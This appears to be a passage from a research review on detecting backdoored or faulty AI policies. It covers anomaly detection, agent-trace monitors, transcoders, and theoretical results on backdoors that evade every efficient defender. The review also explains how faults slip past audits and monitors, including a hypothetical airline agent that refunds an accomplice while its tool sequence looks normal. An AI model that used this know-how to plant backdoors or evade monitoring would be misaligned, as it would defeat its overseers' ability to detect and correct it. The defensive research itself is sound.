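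TMT did much better, with an AUC near 1, but it still made some errors at the thresholds it used. On new tasks, it caught 83.4% of GoBA runs with 8.6% false alarms and 73.6% of DropVLA runs with none. TMT selects the pair of adjacent layers that its second model watches after its first model has caught an attack on a familiar task, so these results assume that the attacker has already attacked once where the detector was strong. On a real robot arm with two new tasks, RND and TMT both caught every GoBA run without a false alarm, so RND's failure in simulation may not hold in every setting.

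*TMT* also describes a repair that distils a backdoored policy into a copy trained to take the original's normal action whether or not the trigger is in view. This raised the success rate with triggers present from at most 0.4% to between 92% and 96%, and changed success without triggers by at most 2.2 percentage points. The backdoored policy evidently retains clean behaviour that a copy can learn. But the copy was trained on images containing the trigger, so the experiment does not show how a surrogate fitted only to clean states would react to a trigger.

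### The usual action for an unusual reason

Suppose a pedestrian steps out next to a yellow sticker. The tree outputs "stop" and the robot stops, so they agree. But the robot may have stopped because of the sticker, in which case it could also stop at a sticker on a railway line. Any score computed only from the two chosen actions is the same in every state where they match, so its AUC for finding the backdoor within those states is exactly 0.5.

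Mechanistic anomaly detection, proposed by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano in 2022, is an attempt to find such cases. It aims to detect when an output was not produced by the usual process, without requiring anyone to understand that process. A detector learns what happens inside the network on trusted examples and flags an input if something different happens, even if the output looks normal.

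To test this idea, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, trained models to answer correctly when the name Alice is in the prompt and to follow a faulty rule when the name is Bob. For example, under Bob's rule, a city is in the northern hemisphere if its longitude is positive. The model should say that Tokyo is in the northern hemisphere under either name, though for different reasons, but should say that New York is only when the name is Alice.

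Mallen and colleagues fitted a detector to easy questions with Alice's name and tested whether it could tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's. The best versions had an average AUC of 0.95, but a detector could get this result just by reacting to the name. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) made the test harder by using 16 names for each character and evaluating the detectors on names that were not in the trusted examples. Detection got worse on most tasks.

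Their results also show how well detectors work when the answer doesn't distinguish Alice from Bob. The table lists the average AUC for questions on which Alice and Bob give the same answer and for questions on which they differ. Both detectors use internal activity. The first measures its Mahalanobis distance from the trusted examples, while the second also learns from unlabelled test questions.

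| Model | Detector | Same answer | Different answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.828 | 0.790 |
| Mistral 7B | With unlabelled test data | 0.926 | 0.964 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Mahalanobis distance | 0.750 | 0.712 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | With unlabelled test data | 0.806 | 0.766 |

Detection was about as good when the answers matched, a case in which comparing outputs would detect nothing. But the similarity of the two columns also suggests that the detectors may mostly react to the model recognising a Bob-like name rather than to the faulty reasoning that follows. A real backdoor may not have a sign that is so easy to detect.

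The results varied widely between tasks. On arithmetic, the detectors' average AUC was between 0.86 and 0.97 for both models. On classifying reviews as positive or not, it was 0.49 for Mistral and 0.53 for Llama, although both models had learned to answer differently for the two characters. Johnston and colleagues conclude that no detector works across all models and tasks, and that the methods need to improve before anyone uses them where the stakes are high.

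### Testing whether two decisions depend on the same mechanism

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) repeatedly make small changes to the network's weights and observe which outputs are affected together, rather than looking at internal activity. If two decisions depend on the same mechanism, a change that weakens one should also weaken the other.

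1. Collect trusted inputs, for which the network is known to work in the normal way.
2. Draw many slightly altered copies of the network, all close to the original.
3. For each copy, compute the loss on every trusted input. The loss is high if the copy gives a low probability to the right output.
4. Do the same for the new input, but treat the original network's own output as the right one.
5. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input across the copies, and average the correlations. A low average is a sign of an unusual mechanism.

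For example, suppose three altered copies of the robot's network have losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 0.2 on a trusted stop for a pedestrian. If their losses on a new stop are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, the correlation is 1, so the new stop probably depends on the same mechanism. If the losses are instead 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2, the correlation is 0, and the new stop appears to have a different cause, even though the robot stopped in every case and the tree may have agreed each time.

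The method has a theoretical justification. To a first approximation, the covariance between the losses on inputs z and x is

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x), where Σ = (βH + γI)⁻¹.

The gradients ∇ℓ show which weight changes affect each loss, H measures how sharply the loss on trusted inputs curves in each direction, and β and γ set how far the copies may stray. A backdoor that leaves normal performance intact has to depend mostly on directions in which the trusted loss is flat, while normal behaviour depends mostly on the sharply curved ones. If these sets of directions were completely separate, the product would be zero, but in practice they overlap somewhat, so the correlation is low but not zero.

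Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested defences on 25 combinations of attack and image dataset. They scored each defence by how much it reduced the attack's success, minus any loss of normal accuracy, on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. With 5% of the training data poisoned, the team's best method for judging inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, and the next best defence averaged 0.83. With 0.1% poisoned, the scores were only 0.63 and 0.59.

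On backdoored language models, the new method's AUC was between 0.98 and 1.00. One model gave a hostile reply whenever a short biography implied that the user was a software engineer. The new method detected this with an AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.55 for the Mahalanobis distance. In most of these tests the backdoor also changed the output, so comparing outputs might have caught it too. Lyons Keenan and colleagues report more relevant evidence from a test on quirky models, where the correlations separated inputs by the character in the prompt as well as by the answer.

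This check is too slow to run at every step of a delivery. It took about 12 seconds per input for a language model with 2 billion parameters, compared with 0.1 seconds for methods based on internal activity. Lyons Keenan and colleagues recommend it as a second check on inputs that a faster monitor flags. An engineer with a surrogate could sensibly also run it on a random sample of states where the robot and the tree agree, since the disagreement alarm never covers those.

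An unusual mechanism can be harmless. The first time the robot stops at a level-crossing barrier, it may well rely on something that none of the trusted stops involved. The trusted examples also have to be decisions the agent made for acceptable reasons. The car that stops on the ramp does so for the same reason every time, so mechanistic anomaly detection won't flag it if the trusted examples come from the car's own runs. Exposing that fault still requires a trusted policy or someone who reads the rules.

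## Surrogates of language-model agents and of their inner workings

An agent's rules are harder to read when the agent is a language model. Such an agent reads a task, calls a tool such as a file search or a refund form, reads the result, and repeats this for dozens of steps. Its state is all the text so far, which is far too much for a small decision tree to represent. A readable surrogate can therefore capture only part of the agent. It can model just the order in which the agent uses its tools, or it can replace parts of the network with readable components and track what the replacements miss.

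### Turning tool logs into a state machine

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, build a finite automaton, the kind of diagram that Weiss and colleagues extracted from networks that read strings. Weiss and colleagues could query their networks, whereas this method needs only logs of past runs:

1. Replace each message in a log with a short label, such as the name of the tool that the agent called or the role of whoever wrote the message.
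2. Arrange the label sequences in a tree, where runs share a branch until they differ.
3. Merge all points in the tree that come right after the same label.
4. Delete any transition that occurred only once, unless there is no other way out of its state.

For example, a run might have the labels user, search, edit, search, execute. The tree has one point for the search after the user's message and another for the search after the edit. Merging them gives a single "search" state, so the automaton has a loop from search to edit and back.

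The resulting automaton always has one state per label plus a starting state. On twelve public datasets, mostly of coding, web-browsing and customer-service agents, the automata had 7 to 43 states. An engineer can draw one on a single page, but it contains little more than a list of which label can follow which.

To measure disagreement, Cho and colleagues estimate how likely each step is. If label a followed state q in the logs C(q, a) times, and there are K labels, then

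P(a | q) = (C(q, a) + 1) / (Σ C(q, b) + K),

where the sum runs over all labels b. The added 1 and K keep the probability of a step that never occurred above zero. The surprise of a step is −log₂ P(a | q), in bits, and the cross-entropy of a run with T steps is its average surprise:

CE = −(1/T) Σ log₂ P(aₜ | qₜ).

Suppose a coding agent's logs use five labels: user, search, edit, execute and submit. If an edit followed 74 of 95 searches, the estimated probability of an edit after a search is 75/100. The table shows the calculation for the run above, with invented probabilities for the other steps.

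| State | Next label | Probability | Surprise (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | User | 96% | 0.06 |
| User | Search | 80% | 0.32 |
| Search | Edit | 75% | 0.42 |
| Edit | Search | 25% | 2.00 |
| Search | Execute | 20% | 2.32 |

The cross-entropy is 5.12/5 ≈ 1.02 bits. Suppose another run gets stuck, and the agent keeps changing the same line and rerunning the same failing test. If running the code after an edit has a probability of 50%, and editing after running the code has a probability of 70%, each two-step round adds 1.00 + 0.51 bits. The average surprise approaches 0.76 bits per step, so the stuck run looks more normal than the productive one.

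### How well surprise predicts failure

Cho and colleagues report a highest AUC of 0.94 for predicting which runs fail, achieved on customer-service agents at a simulated phone company. The AUC was 0.89 on ATBench, where runs are labeled safe or unsafe, and 0.80 on runs of SWE-agent, a system for fixing software bugs.

These results come from a classifier trained on labelled successes and failures. Five of its inputs are based on surprise, and the others include how often the agent visits each state, how long its messages are there, and how often errors occur. In a separate comparison on SWE-agent, cross-entropy alone had an AUC of 0.45, slightly worse than guessing. This may be partly because 44% of the failures in that dataset were long runs spent mostly in an editing loop. On SWE-smith, another set of coding runs, cross-entropy alone did as well as the features computed for each state,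 with an AUC of 0.72.

The automaton also adds less than the headline figure suggests. On SWE-agent, a classifier that used only statistics of the label sequence had an AUC of 0.793, compared with 0.813 for one that used the features from each state. Whether the automaton can replay a run does not help distinguish successful runs from failed ones (AUC of about 0.5), because it can replay nearly every step of both.

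Since the logs include failed runs, low surprise only means that a step is common. An engineer who wants surprise to indicate a departure from acceptable behaviour should fit the automaton to runs that people have judged acceptable.

Cho and colleagues also simulated a monitor that could stop a run early. It uses only limits on how much a run loops and how many different states it visits, not surprise. In the table, lift is the monitor's precision divided by the precision of flagging every run.

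| Agent runs | Precision | Recall | Lift | Average point at which it stops a run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 85.9% | 95.5% | 1.02 | 32% |
| tau2-bench, airline | 76.0% | 79.2% | 1.27 | 56% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 31.0% | 60.0% | 0.95 | 63% |
| SWE-smith | 16.0% | 100% | 1.00 | 17% |

The monitor clearly beats flagging every run only on the airline runs of tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. On the retail runs, it does slightly worse than flagging runs at random. Its precision on SWE-agent looks high because 84.3% of the test runs failed. The precision and recall imply that the monitor also stopped more than 80% of the successful runs. At the same recall and false-alarm rate, its precision would be about 11% for an agent that fails 10% of the time.

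Raising the looping limit from 0.778 to 0.957 makes the monitor more useful. At the higher limit, it caught only 11.3% of the SWE-agent failures but raised no false alarms. But the test set had only about 63 successful runs, so by the 3/n rule the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 5%.

### One automaton for four language models

The tau2-bench runs come from four language models: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Cho and colleagues built one automaton for each set of tasks from all four models' runs, and it replayed every model's held-out runs perfectly. Because the automaton already included each model's patterns of behavior, a better test is to build it from one model's runs and replay another's. In that test, it could still replay 96.2% of steps for airline tasks, 97.2% for retail and 99.0% for the phone company.

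They conclude that the tools, tasks and prompts shape these sequences more than the language model does. An engineer who switches to a new model may therefore be able to keep the automaton. The failure predictors carry over less well, with their average AUC falling from 0.877 on the model they were trained on to 0.786 on the others.

For a safety check, however, it means that the surrogate describes the agent's working environment more than the agent. For example, one airline agent might refund customers who are entitled to a refund, while another sends refunds to an accomplice's account. If both read a message, look up a booking, issue a refund and reply, the two runs have exactly the same surprise at every step, because the labels contain the names of the tools but not the account numbers. Disagreement with this kind of surrogate can reveal an agent that uses tools in a strange order, but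 not one that uses them in the normal order for the wrong purpose.

More detailed labels would help in this example, such as one for refunds to the original payment card and another for all other refunds. But somebody has to think of the distinction first, and every extra label spreads the same logs over more states, which makes the probabilities less reliable. Some labels also stand for messages from customers or tools, so high surprise may have nothing to do with the agent's own choices.

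### A surrogate that predicts harm

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) starts from distinctions that an expert considers important for safety. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard uses recorded runs to estimate the probability of moving from each state to each other state. This gives a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard then computes the probability that the current run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold.

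For example, suppose the stove is on and the robot is in the kitchen. At the next step, it turns the stove off with probability 70%, which ends the danger, and leaves with probability 30%. Once it is away, it returns in time with probability 80% and stays away too long with probability 20%. If k and a are the probabilities of eventual harm from the kitchen and from elsewhere, then

k = 0.3a and a = 0.2 + 0.8k.

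The solution is k ≈ 0.08 and a ≈ 0.26, so the probability of staying safe is 92% in the kitchen and 74% elsewhere. With θ = 0.9, ProbGuard intervenes as soon as the robot leaves the kitchen, but with θ = 0.7 it does not intervene before the robot breaks the rule.

Wang and colleagues tested ProbGuard on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, using 30 recorded runs per task. ProbGuard either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

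| Intervention | θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping at θ = 0.9 prevented nearly all unsafe runs but cut completed tasks by more than 80%. A warning kept most of the completed tasks and prevented about two-thirds of the unsafe runs, so it seems the better response when a mistake is not catastrophic.

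The choice of threshold mattered just as much in tests with Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. At θ = 0.7, ProbGuard gave its earliest warning, 38.7 seconds before a collision, but it also raised an alarm in every safe run. At θ = 0.3, it raised no alarms in the safe runs, and its warnings in the two collision scenarios came 0.3 and 12.6 seconds before the collision. Each scenario was run only 30 times, while a formal guarantee with an error of at most 10 percentage points would have required at least 185 runs.

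Cho and colleagues ran ProbGuard on five of their own datasets and found AUCs of 0.53 to 0.72, compared with 0.70 to 0.94 for their classifier. But they had no expert distinctions for these tasks, so they used the labels as states and treated those most associated with failure as unsafe. This removed the expert knowledge of danger that ProbGuard relies on. The comparison shows that ProbGuard depends on an expert, much as XPOMCP does, but it is little evidence of how well ProbGuard performs with one.

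ProbGuard raises an alarm when the surrogate predicts harm, not when the agent and surrogate disagree, so it goes off even if the agent is doing exactly what it usually does. It therefore suits common, predictable failures, such as leaving the stove on, which a surprise score would treat as normal. It would miss a dangerous action that the expert's distinctions do not describe. A surprise score would also miss that action if it left the sequence of labels unchanged.

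### Replacing parts of the network

Tool logs don't show why an agent issued a refund, so researchers look inside the network to find out. Most layers of a language model contain an attention block, which moves information between words, and an MLP block, which processes it at each word. An MLP block is hard to interpret because many of its neurons respond to several unrelated things.

Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are small networks that translate this activity into more readable units called features. A sparse autoencoder rewrites the activity at one point in the network as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A transcoder imitates a whole MLP block. Given the block's input x, it approximates the output y(x) by

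ŷ(x) = Σ zᵢ(x) dᵢ,

apart from a constant, where dᵢ is what feature i adds to the output and zᵢ(x) is how active the feature is. Nearly all the zᵢ are zero for any one input, so a person can look at the few active features and try to work out what each responds to. A cross-layer transcoder is a variant whose features can also contribute to the outputs of later layers.

The approximation leaves an error term, e(x) = y(x) − ŷ(x). *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes how researchers handle it when they analyse a single input:

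1. Run the original model and record the output of every MLP block.
2. Run the transcoders and compute the error term for each block at each word.
3. Replace every block with its transcoder plus the recorded error terms.
4. Trace how strongly each feature and each error term influences later features and the final output.

The result is a local replacement model. It gives the same output as the original only on this input, since the error terms would be different for any other. The perfect match is not evidence that the features explain anything. A transcoder that always outputs zero would also give a perfect match, because the error terms would then contain the entire output of every block.

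### How much the replacements reproduce

Without error terms, the match is far from perfect. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents software for training cross-layer transcoders, reports results for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, both very small by current standards. The transcoders explained about 70–80% of the variance in the blocks' outputs. The replacement score, which is the share of influence from input to output that passes through features rather than error terms, was about 0.8. The completeness score, which measures the same share over single steps, was 0.95. Small gaps can compound along a path, and four steps at 0.95 each would give 0.81.

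Another common measure is loss recovery. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review of interpretability research for AI safety, define it as

(L_reconstructed − L_ablated) / (L_original − L_ablated),

where L is the model's loss at predicting text and "ablated" means that someone has knocked out the component, for example by setting its output to zero. This measure can make a poor match look good. Suppose the loss is 2.0 for the original model, 8.0 with the component knocked out, and 2.6 with the reconstruction. The recovery is 90%, but the typical probability of the correct next word has fallen by 45%, since e^(−0.6) ≈ 0.55.

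Better reconstruction also doesn't guarantee a better match in behaviour. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) compares transcoders with a simpler replacement that keeps only the most active neurons in each MLP block and applies a trained linear correction to the result. On Gemma 3 4B, the simpler replacement left much more of the variance unexplained than the transcoders did, but the KL divergence between its predictions and the original model's was lower. Part of what the transcoders reconstruct evidently has little effect on the model's behaviour.

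Replacement models also take a lot of computation to train. *CLT-Forge* reports that training one for Llama-3.2-1B, a model with about one billion parameters, took 17 hours on eight high-end processors. Barez and colleagues say that training one for a nine-billion-parameter model takes thousands of processor-hours, and they consider the method infeasible for the largest models.

### Whether a large error term is a warning sign

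An error term is a fidelity gap that an engineer can measure for every input, so it is an appealing candidate for an alarm. Errors may be larger on unusual inputs because developers fit transcoders to ordinary text, which doesn't ensure a good match elsewhere. The same is true of the student networks that detect defective products. The 2023 study of simplified transformers also found that fidelity could drop on new kinds of input.

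But the background level of error is high. *CLT-Forge* reports a replacement score of 0.77 for GPT-2 completing the sentence "The opposite of 'large' is", so almost a quarter of the influence passed through error terms even though the input was very ordinary. An alarm would have to pick out unusual inputs against that background. Harmless but rare inputs, such as an uncommon surname or an obscure programming language, could also produce large errors.

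Some unusual inputs may not produce a large error. The lava trigger that Vyas and colleagues studied was a rare arrangement of familiar squares, and a trigger made of familiar words could similarly activate features that the transcoder reproduces well. Barez and colleagues warn that features learned from one kind of data can respond unreliably to another, which leads to missed warnings and false ones.

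The results of Shabalin and Piotrowski suggest a further problem, which is that the size of an error is a poor measure of its importance. It seems more sensible to score an error by its effect on the output. An engineer could delete the error terms, run the replacement model, and compare its action probabilities with the original's. Suppose the original agent issues a refund with probability 90%. If deleting the errors lowers this to 20%, the KL divergence is

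0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.15,

and the readable features evidently do not account for the refund. If the probability only falls to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002, and the errors hardly matter for this decision however large they are.

Deleting all the errors at once lets mistakes build up from layer to layer, so even normal inputs will have a divergence well above zero. The score therefore needs to be calibrated on normal runs and compared with simpler detectors, like any other disagreement score. A high score would mean the explanation is missing something, which could be a backdoor or just a gap in the dictionary. Mechanistic anomaly detection could then be a second check on the flagged inputs.

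### The proxy fidelity problem

A low error doesn't show that the replacement works the same way as the original. Two networks can give the same outputs through different computations, so the replacement and the original may each contain mechanisms that the other lacks. Barez and colleagues call this the proxy fidelity problem. If researchers search a replacement model for deceptive mechanisms and find none, the original may still have one.

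There is evidence that transcoders compute some things differently from the original block. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons in that block. In the late layers of Gemma models, these copies accounted for 58% to 83% of all feature activity, with the highest share in the largest model. The copies responded to small changes in the input as the original block did. The remaining features mostly did not, and they varied more between training runs.

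When Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders with about 32,000 features on the same layer from different random seeds, only about 9,800 features had a close match in the other run. With a million features, about 22,000 did. As with decision trees, it therefore makes sense to train several replacements and rely mainly on what they have in common. A feature that appears in only one run could still correspond to something real, but a finding based on it needs separate confirmation in the original model.

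An analysis may also cover only part of a model. Barez and colleagues give a hypothetical case in which researchers have examined 30% of a model's computations and report that they found no deception circuit, though one could be in the other 70%. High average fidelity is only weak evidence against such a circuit, because a behaviour that occurs in one input out of 100,000 barely affects the average. Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers state what share of the model they examined and with which tools, and that they also test the model's behaviour.

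A positive finding is easier to check. If the replacement contains a feature that seems to cause improper refunds, researchers can test whether the original depends on the same thing. Barez and colleagues suggest interchange interventions for such tests. For the airline agent, one could work like this:

1. Choose one request that leads to a proper refund and another that leads to an improper one.
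2. In the replacement model, copy the suspicious feature's activity from the improper case into the proper one, and record how the output changes.
3. Make the corresponding change to the original model's internal activity.
4. Repeat this for many pairs of requests, and check whether the outputs of both models change in the same way.

If they do, the feature probably corresponds to something the original uses. The test can't reveal a mechanism the replacement lacks, because there is no feature to copy. Researchers could also train replacements to pass such tests, which may make the match closer, but only for the mechanisms and inputs the tests cover.

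## Whether a policy can hide inside the fidelity gap

An audit can miss a mechanism because the surrogate lacks it. This is more worrying if somebody planted the mechanism and wanted the audit to miss it, or if training produced a policy that behaves well only in conditions like those of the test. Comparing the policy with its surrogate can miss a fault because the fault is too rare to appear among the audit states, thousands of harmless disagreements obscure it, or the surrogate has copied it.

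### How a fault escapes the comparison

Suppose the delivery robot does something dangerous in one state out of a million. By the 3/n rule, an engineer must sample about three million independent states for a 95% chance of including at least one such state. A sample of 10,000 has a 1% chance. The fault changes the tree's fidelity by at most 0.0001 percentage points, but 1,000 robots that each drive for ten hours a day and make ten decisions a second would encounter such a state about 360 times a day.

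After sampling a state where the fault occurs, a reviewer still has to find it among the other disagreements. If the tree disagrees with the robot in 5% of states, a sample of three million contains about 150,000 disagreements, of which about three come from the fault. At one minute per disagreement, checking them all takes 2,500 hours. A score threshold shortens the list but may drop the fault, since a tampered agent's Q-values can make a harmful action look like the right one.

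A fault that the surrogate copies causes no disagreement, and looking harder for rare faults can make copying more likely. For example, if the engineer adds thousands of sticker states to the records used to fit the tree, the tree may learn to stop at stickers too. Using the added states only for comparison is therefore safer.

### A game between an attacker and a defender

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask how well any defender could do against a hidden fault. Their paper comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation. They treat the agent as a function that answers yes or no, for example to the question of whether the robot stops in a given state, and study the following game:

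1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses how common each input is and picks an original function f.
2. Chance draws one input from this distribution to serve as the trigger, x\*.
3. The attacker picks a changed function f\*. It must differ from f on the trigger, but on no more than a share ε of all inputs.
4. A coin flip determines whether the defender receives f with a random input or f\* with the trigger.
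5. The defender can read the function and see its answers on random inputs, and then has to accept the input as normal or reject it as a trigger.

The defender only has to work out whether the current input activates a backdoor, not whether the function contains one. This resembles a check that runs alongside the robot.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, no defender could do better than guessing. For example, two policies might behave identically except at one street corner, where one stops and the other drives on. An attacker who chose that corner as the trigger could call either policy the original, and the defender could not tell from the policies which label was right. For the same reason, the attacker has to commit to the original function f before learning the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has an exception at the trigger and produce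 f\* by removing it.

### Voting with relearned copies

The defender's method in the main proof is a form of disagreement with surrogates:

1. Draw a small random sample of inputs and label them with the function under test.
2. Learn a copy from the sample and have it predict the answer for the input in question.
3. Repeat this with new samples, say 2,000 times.
4. Reject the input if more than half of the predictions differ from the function's own answer.

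Small samples stop most copies from learning the fault. A sample of 1/(5ε) inputs has at most a 20% chance of including any input on which f and f\* differ, so most copies learn only the original behaviour. But small samples make the copies less accurate. With the best known learning method, a copy trained on m − 1 inputs is wrong with probability at most d/m, where d is the VC dimension of the class of functions.

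The VC dimension measures how flexible a class is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. It is 1 for rules of the form "stop if the nearest object is closer than x metres". Such rules can give either answer at any single distance, but none stops at two metres and drives on at one metre.

Christiano and colleagues prove that the highest confidence any defender can guarantee is

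1 − Θ(dε),

or 50% if that is higher, because the defender can always guess. The symbol Θ means that the chance of failure is proportional to dε, up to constant factors.

In the proof, the defender fails on a normal input only if more than half of the copies are wrong, which has a probability of at most 2d/m. On a trigger, if there are enough copies, changed inputs will almost certainly mislead fewer than a quarter of them. The defender then fails only if at least another quarter are wrong for ordinary reasons, which has a probability of at most 4d/m. The coin flip makes the two cases equally likely, so the overall failure rate is at most about 3d/m, which is less than 15dε. No method can guarantee a failure rate below (d − 1)ε/2, as long as this bound is less than 50%.

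The table applies these formulas to a class with d = 100.

| Share of inputs changed | Inputs per copy | Failure rate, at most | No method can guarantee less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.15% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 20,000 | 1.5% | 0.05% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 200 | no guarantee | 5% |

In the last row, 15dε is 1.5, which is uninformative as a bound because a probability can't exceed 1. Each copy can learn from only 200 inputs, which allows an error rate of about 50%, so the copies' votes may be worthless. The method therefore has no guarantee in this case, though defence may still be possible.

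So the rarity that makes a fault hard to find by sampling also makes it easier to catch when it occurs. In the second row, 2,000 copies use a total of 40 million inputs, including up to about 400 changed ones. A single surrogate fitted to all 40 million might learn the fault. When the inputs are divided among 2,000 copies, only a minority of the copies receive a changed input, and the rest outvote them.

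A low failure rate in the game can still mean many false alarms in use. In the second row, the bound on false alarms is 2d/m, or about 1%. In 100,000 normal decisions, that allows about 1,000 false alarms, while the trigger may occur only once. The game avoids this base-rate problem by making the trigger appear half the time.

### What the guarantee requires

The theorem assumes a randomly chosen trigger and copies that come from a class containing the agent. A deliberately simple surrogate breaks the second condition. In the earlier comparison, all ten trees with four end points disagreed with the robot when it correctly stopped for an object 2.5 metres ahead. Voting cancels only errors that vary from copy to copy, so a vote among 2,000 such trees would still reject this stop every time, because all of them are missing the same question about speed.

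Copies with the agent's architecture would meet this condition, but they would be just as hard to read as the agent. They also have a high VC dimension, d, which for neural networks is roughly comparable to the number of parameters. If d is one million, the proof's bound beats guessing only if fewer than one input in 30 million has changed. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post about the paper, acknowledges that such bounds are notoriously weak for neural networks. Networks usually learn from far fewer examples than the bounds suggest, and the voting method would benefit from that too.

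It makes sense to use both kinds of surrogate in a practical check. Several full-size copies, each trained on a separate small sample, can flag unusual decisions by vote, and a tree can help someone understand those decisions. This check has no formal guarantee, because the robot's records are not independent and ordinary training is not the learning method in the proof. It also takes a lot of computation, but it does not treat every limitation of the tree as suspicious.

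The learning method behind the general bound takes exponential time, but Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists for any class that a fast algorithm can learn from examples. They also describe an alternative that needs less computation. It picks one function at random from those near the function under test, favouring closer ones, and checks whether the two give the same answer. Its guarantee is weaker by only a logarithmic factor. They consider this approach more promising for real backdoors because it needs only one draw and may not require learning a new model from scratch.

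### A test that reads the policy's structure

If the deployed policy is itself a decision tree, there is a much faster test that uses no copies. Suppose the tree has at most s end points, all its inputs are yes-or-no features, and every combination of features is equally common. To check a decision, the defender counts the distinct features k on the path to its end point, and rejects the input if

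2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s,

where δ is the failure rate the defender will tolerate. With s = 1,000 and δ = 1%, the limit is 0.00001, so the test rejects any decision that depends on 17 or more features.

An end point that depends on k features receives 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs. A normal input rarely lands in a very small end point, because even 1,000 end points that each receive at most 0.001% of inputs receive at most 1% in total. A trigger is more likely to land in one. If the original and changed trees disagree on a trigger, they also disagree on every other input that reaches the same two end points. That group can be tiny only if at least one of the two paths is long. The original tree's path is probably short, so the long one is probably in the changed tree.

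The proof requires ε to be below δ²/s², which is one in ten billion in this example. Real states also violate the assumption that all combinations are equally common, since a robot with a red light ahead is usually at a crossing. Long paths can also be useful, and in the pruning experiments rarely used branches turned out to be crucial. So for an ordinary tree policy, a long path is a good reason to inspect the branch but isn't enough to show that it is harmful.

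Christiano and colleagues call this kind of test mechanistic because it examines how the function reached its answer. They have few other examples. An obvious extension to logical formulas would check whether any part of the formula receives an unusual combination of inputs. Thomas Read found a counterexample, a formula that gives the wrong answer on just one input, even though every part of the formula receives only common combinations on that input.

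### Backdoors that no efficient method can detect

Christiano and colleagues prove that the attacker can win the game against any defender with realistic computing power if the functions are sufficiently expressive. Their proof covers Boolean circuits of moderate size, which are about as expressive as neural networks. It relies on standard cryptographic assumptions, including that programs can be obfuscated, meaning rewritten so that nobody can efficiently tell apart the rewritten versions of two programs with the same behaviour.

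To recognise the trigger, a defender needs some idea of what the original function would have answered. The defender cannot learn this from other inputs, because the function's answers look random to anyone without the attacker's secret key. Reading the circuit does not help either, because the obfuscation hides the exception. No efficient method can therefore do noticeably better than guessing, even though the original and changed circuits differ on only one input. Any surrogate would fail too, because it could not learn even the normal behaviour.

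A policy whose answers all look random would have very low fidelity with any readable surrogate, which alone would be a good reason not to deploy it. But the theorem is about the worst case. A policy could be unpredictable in only a few states and still have high average fidelity.

The task is also hard when the defender has the whole model but no particular input to judge. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proved that an attacker can plant backdoors that no efficient test can find. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extended this to all tests, efficient or not, for one class of networks. In these networks, the first layer is a fixed random compression of n inputs into m numbers, and the later layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much. Even with access to all the weights, any test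 for telling tampered networks from honest ones has an advantage over guessing of order √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

This backdoor lets its creator alter any input into a different one that gets almost the same output from the network, but it does not directly make the network take a wrong action. A surrogate that reacts differently to the altered input might therefore still disagree with the network when someone uses the backdoor, even if no earlier inspection could have found the backdoor.

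### Defences that work without finding the backdoor

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) shows that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. One example is a program that adds numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To compute 20 + 30 modulo 100, a user picks a random number, say 47, and has the program compute 20 + 47 and 30 − 47. The correct results are 67 and 83, which the program then adds to get 50. Each of the three calculations has a 15% chance of hitting an error, so an attempt fails at most 45% of the time. If the user repeats this many times with new random numbers, the most common result is almost certainly right.

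Their methods extend this idea to learned models and work even if the attacker chooses the input, which ARC's game does not allow. However, they require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a nearly linear function or a shallow decision tree. This would help readable surrogates if the right behaviour for a robot were close to a shallow tree, but few people would train a neural network for a task that a shallow tree could do.

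How a backdoor was installed also limits how well it can hide. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can only change the labels in the training data. Training then has to learn the trigger rule from labelled examples, so a defender with as many labelled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. If the rule is too hard to learn, both fail. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender either both succeeded or both did no better than chance.

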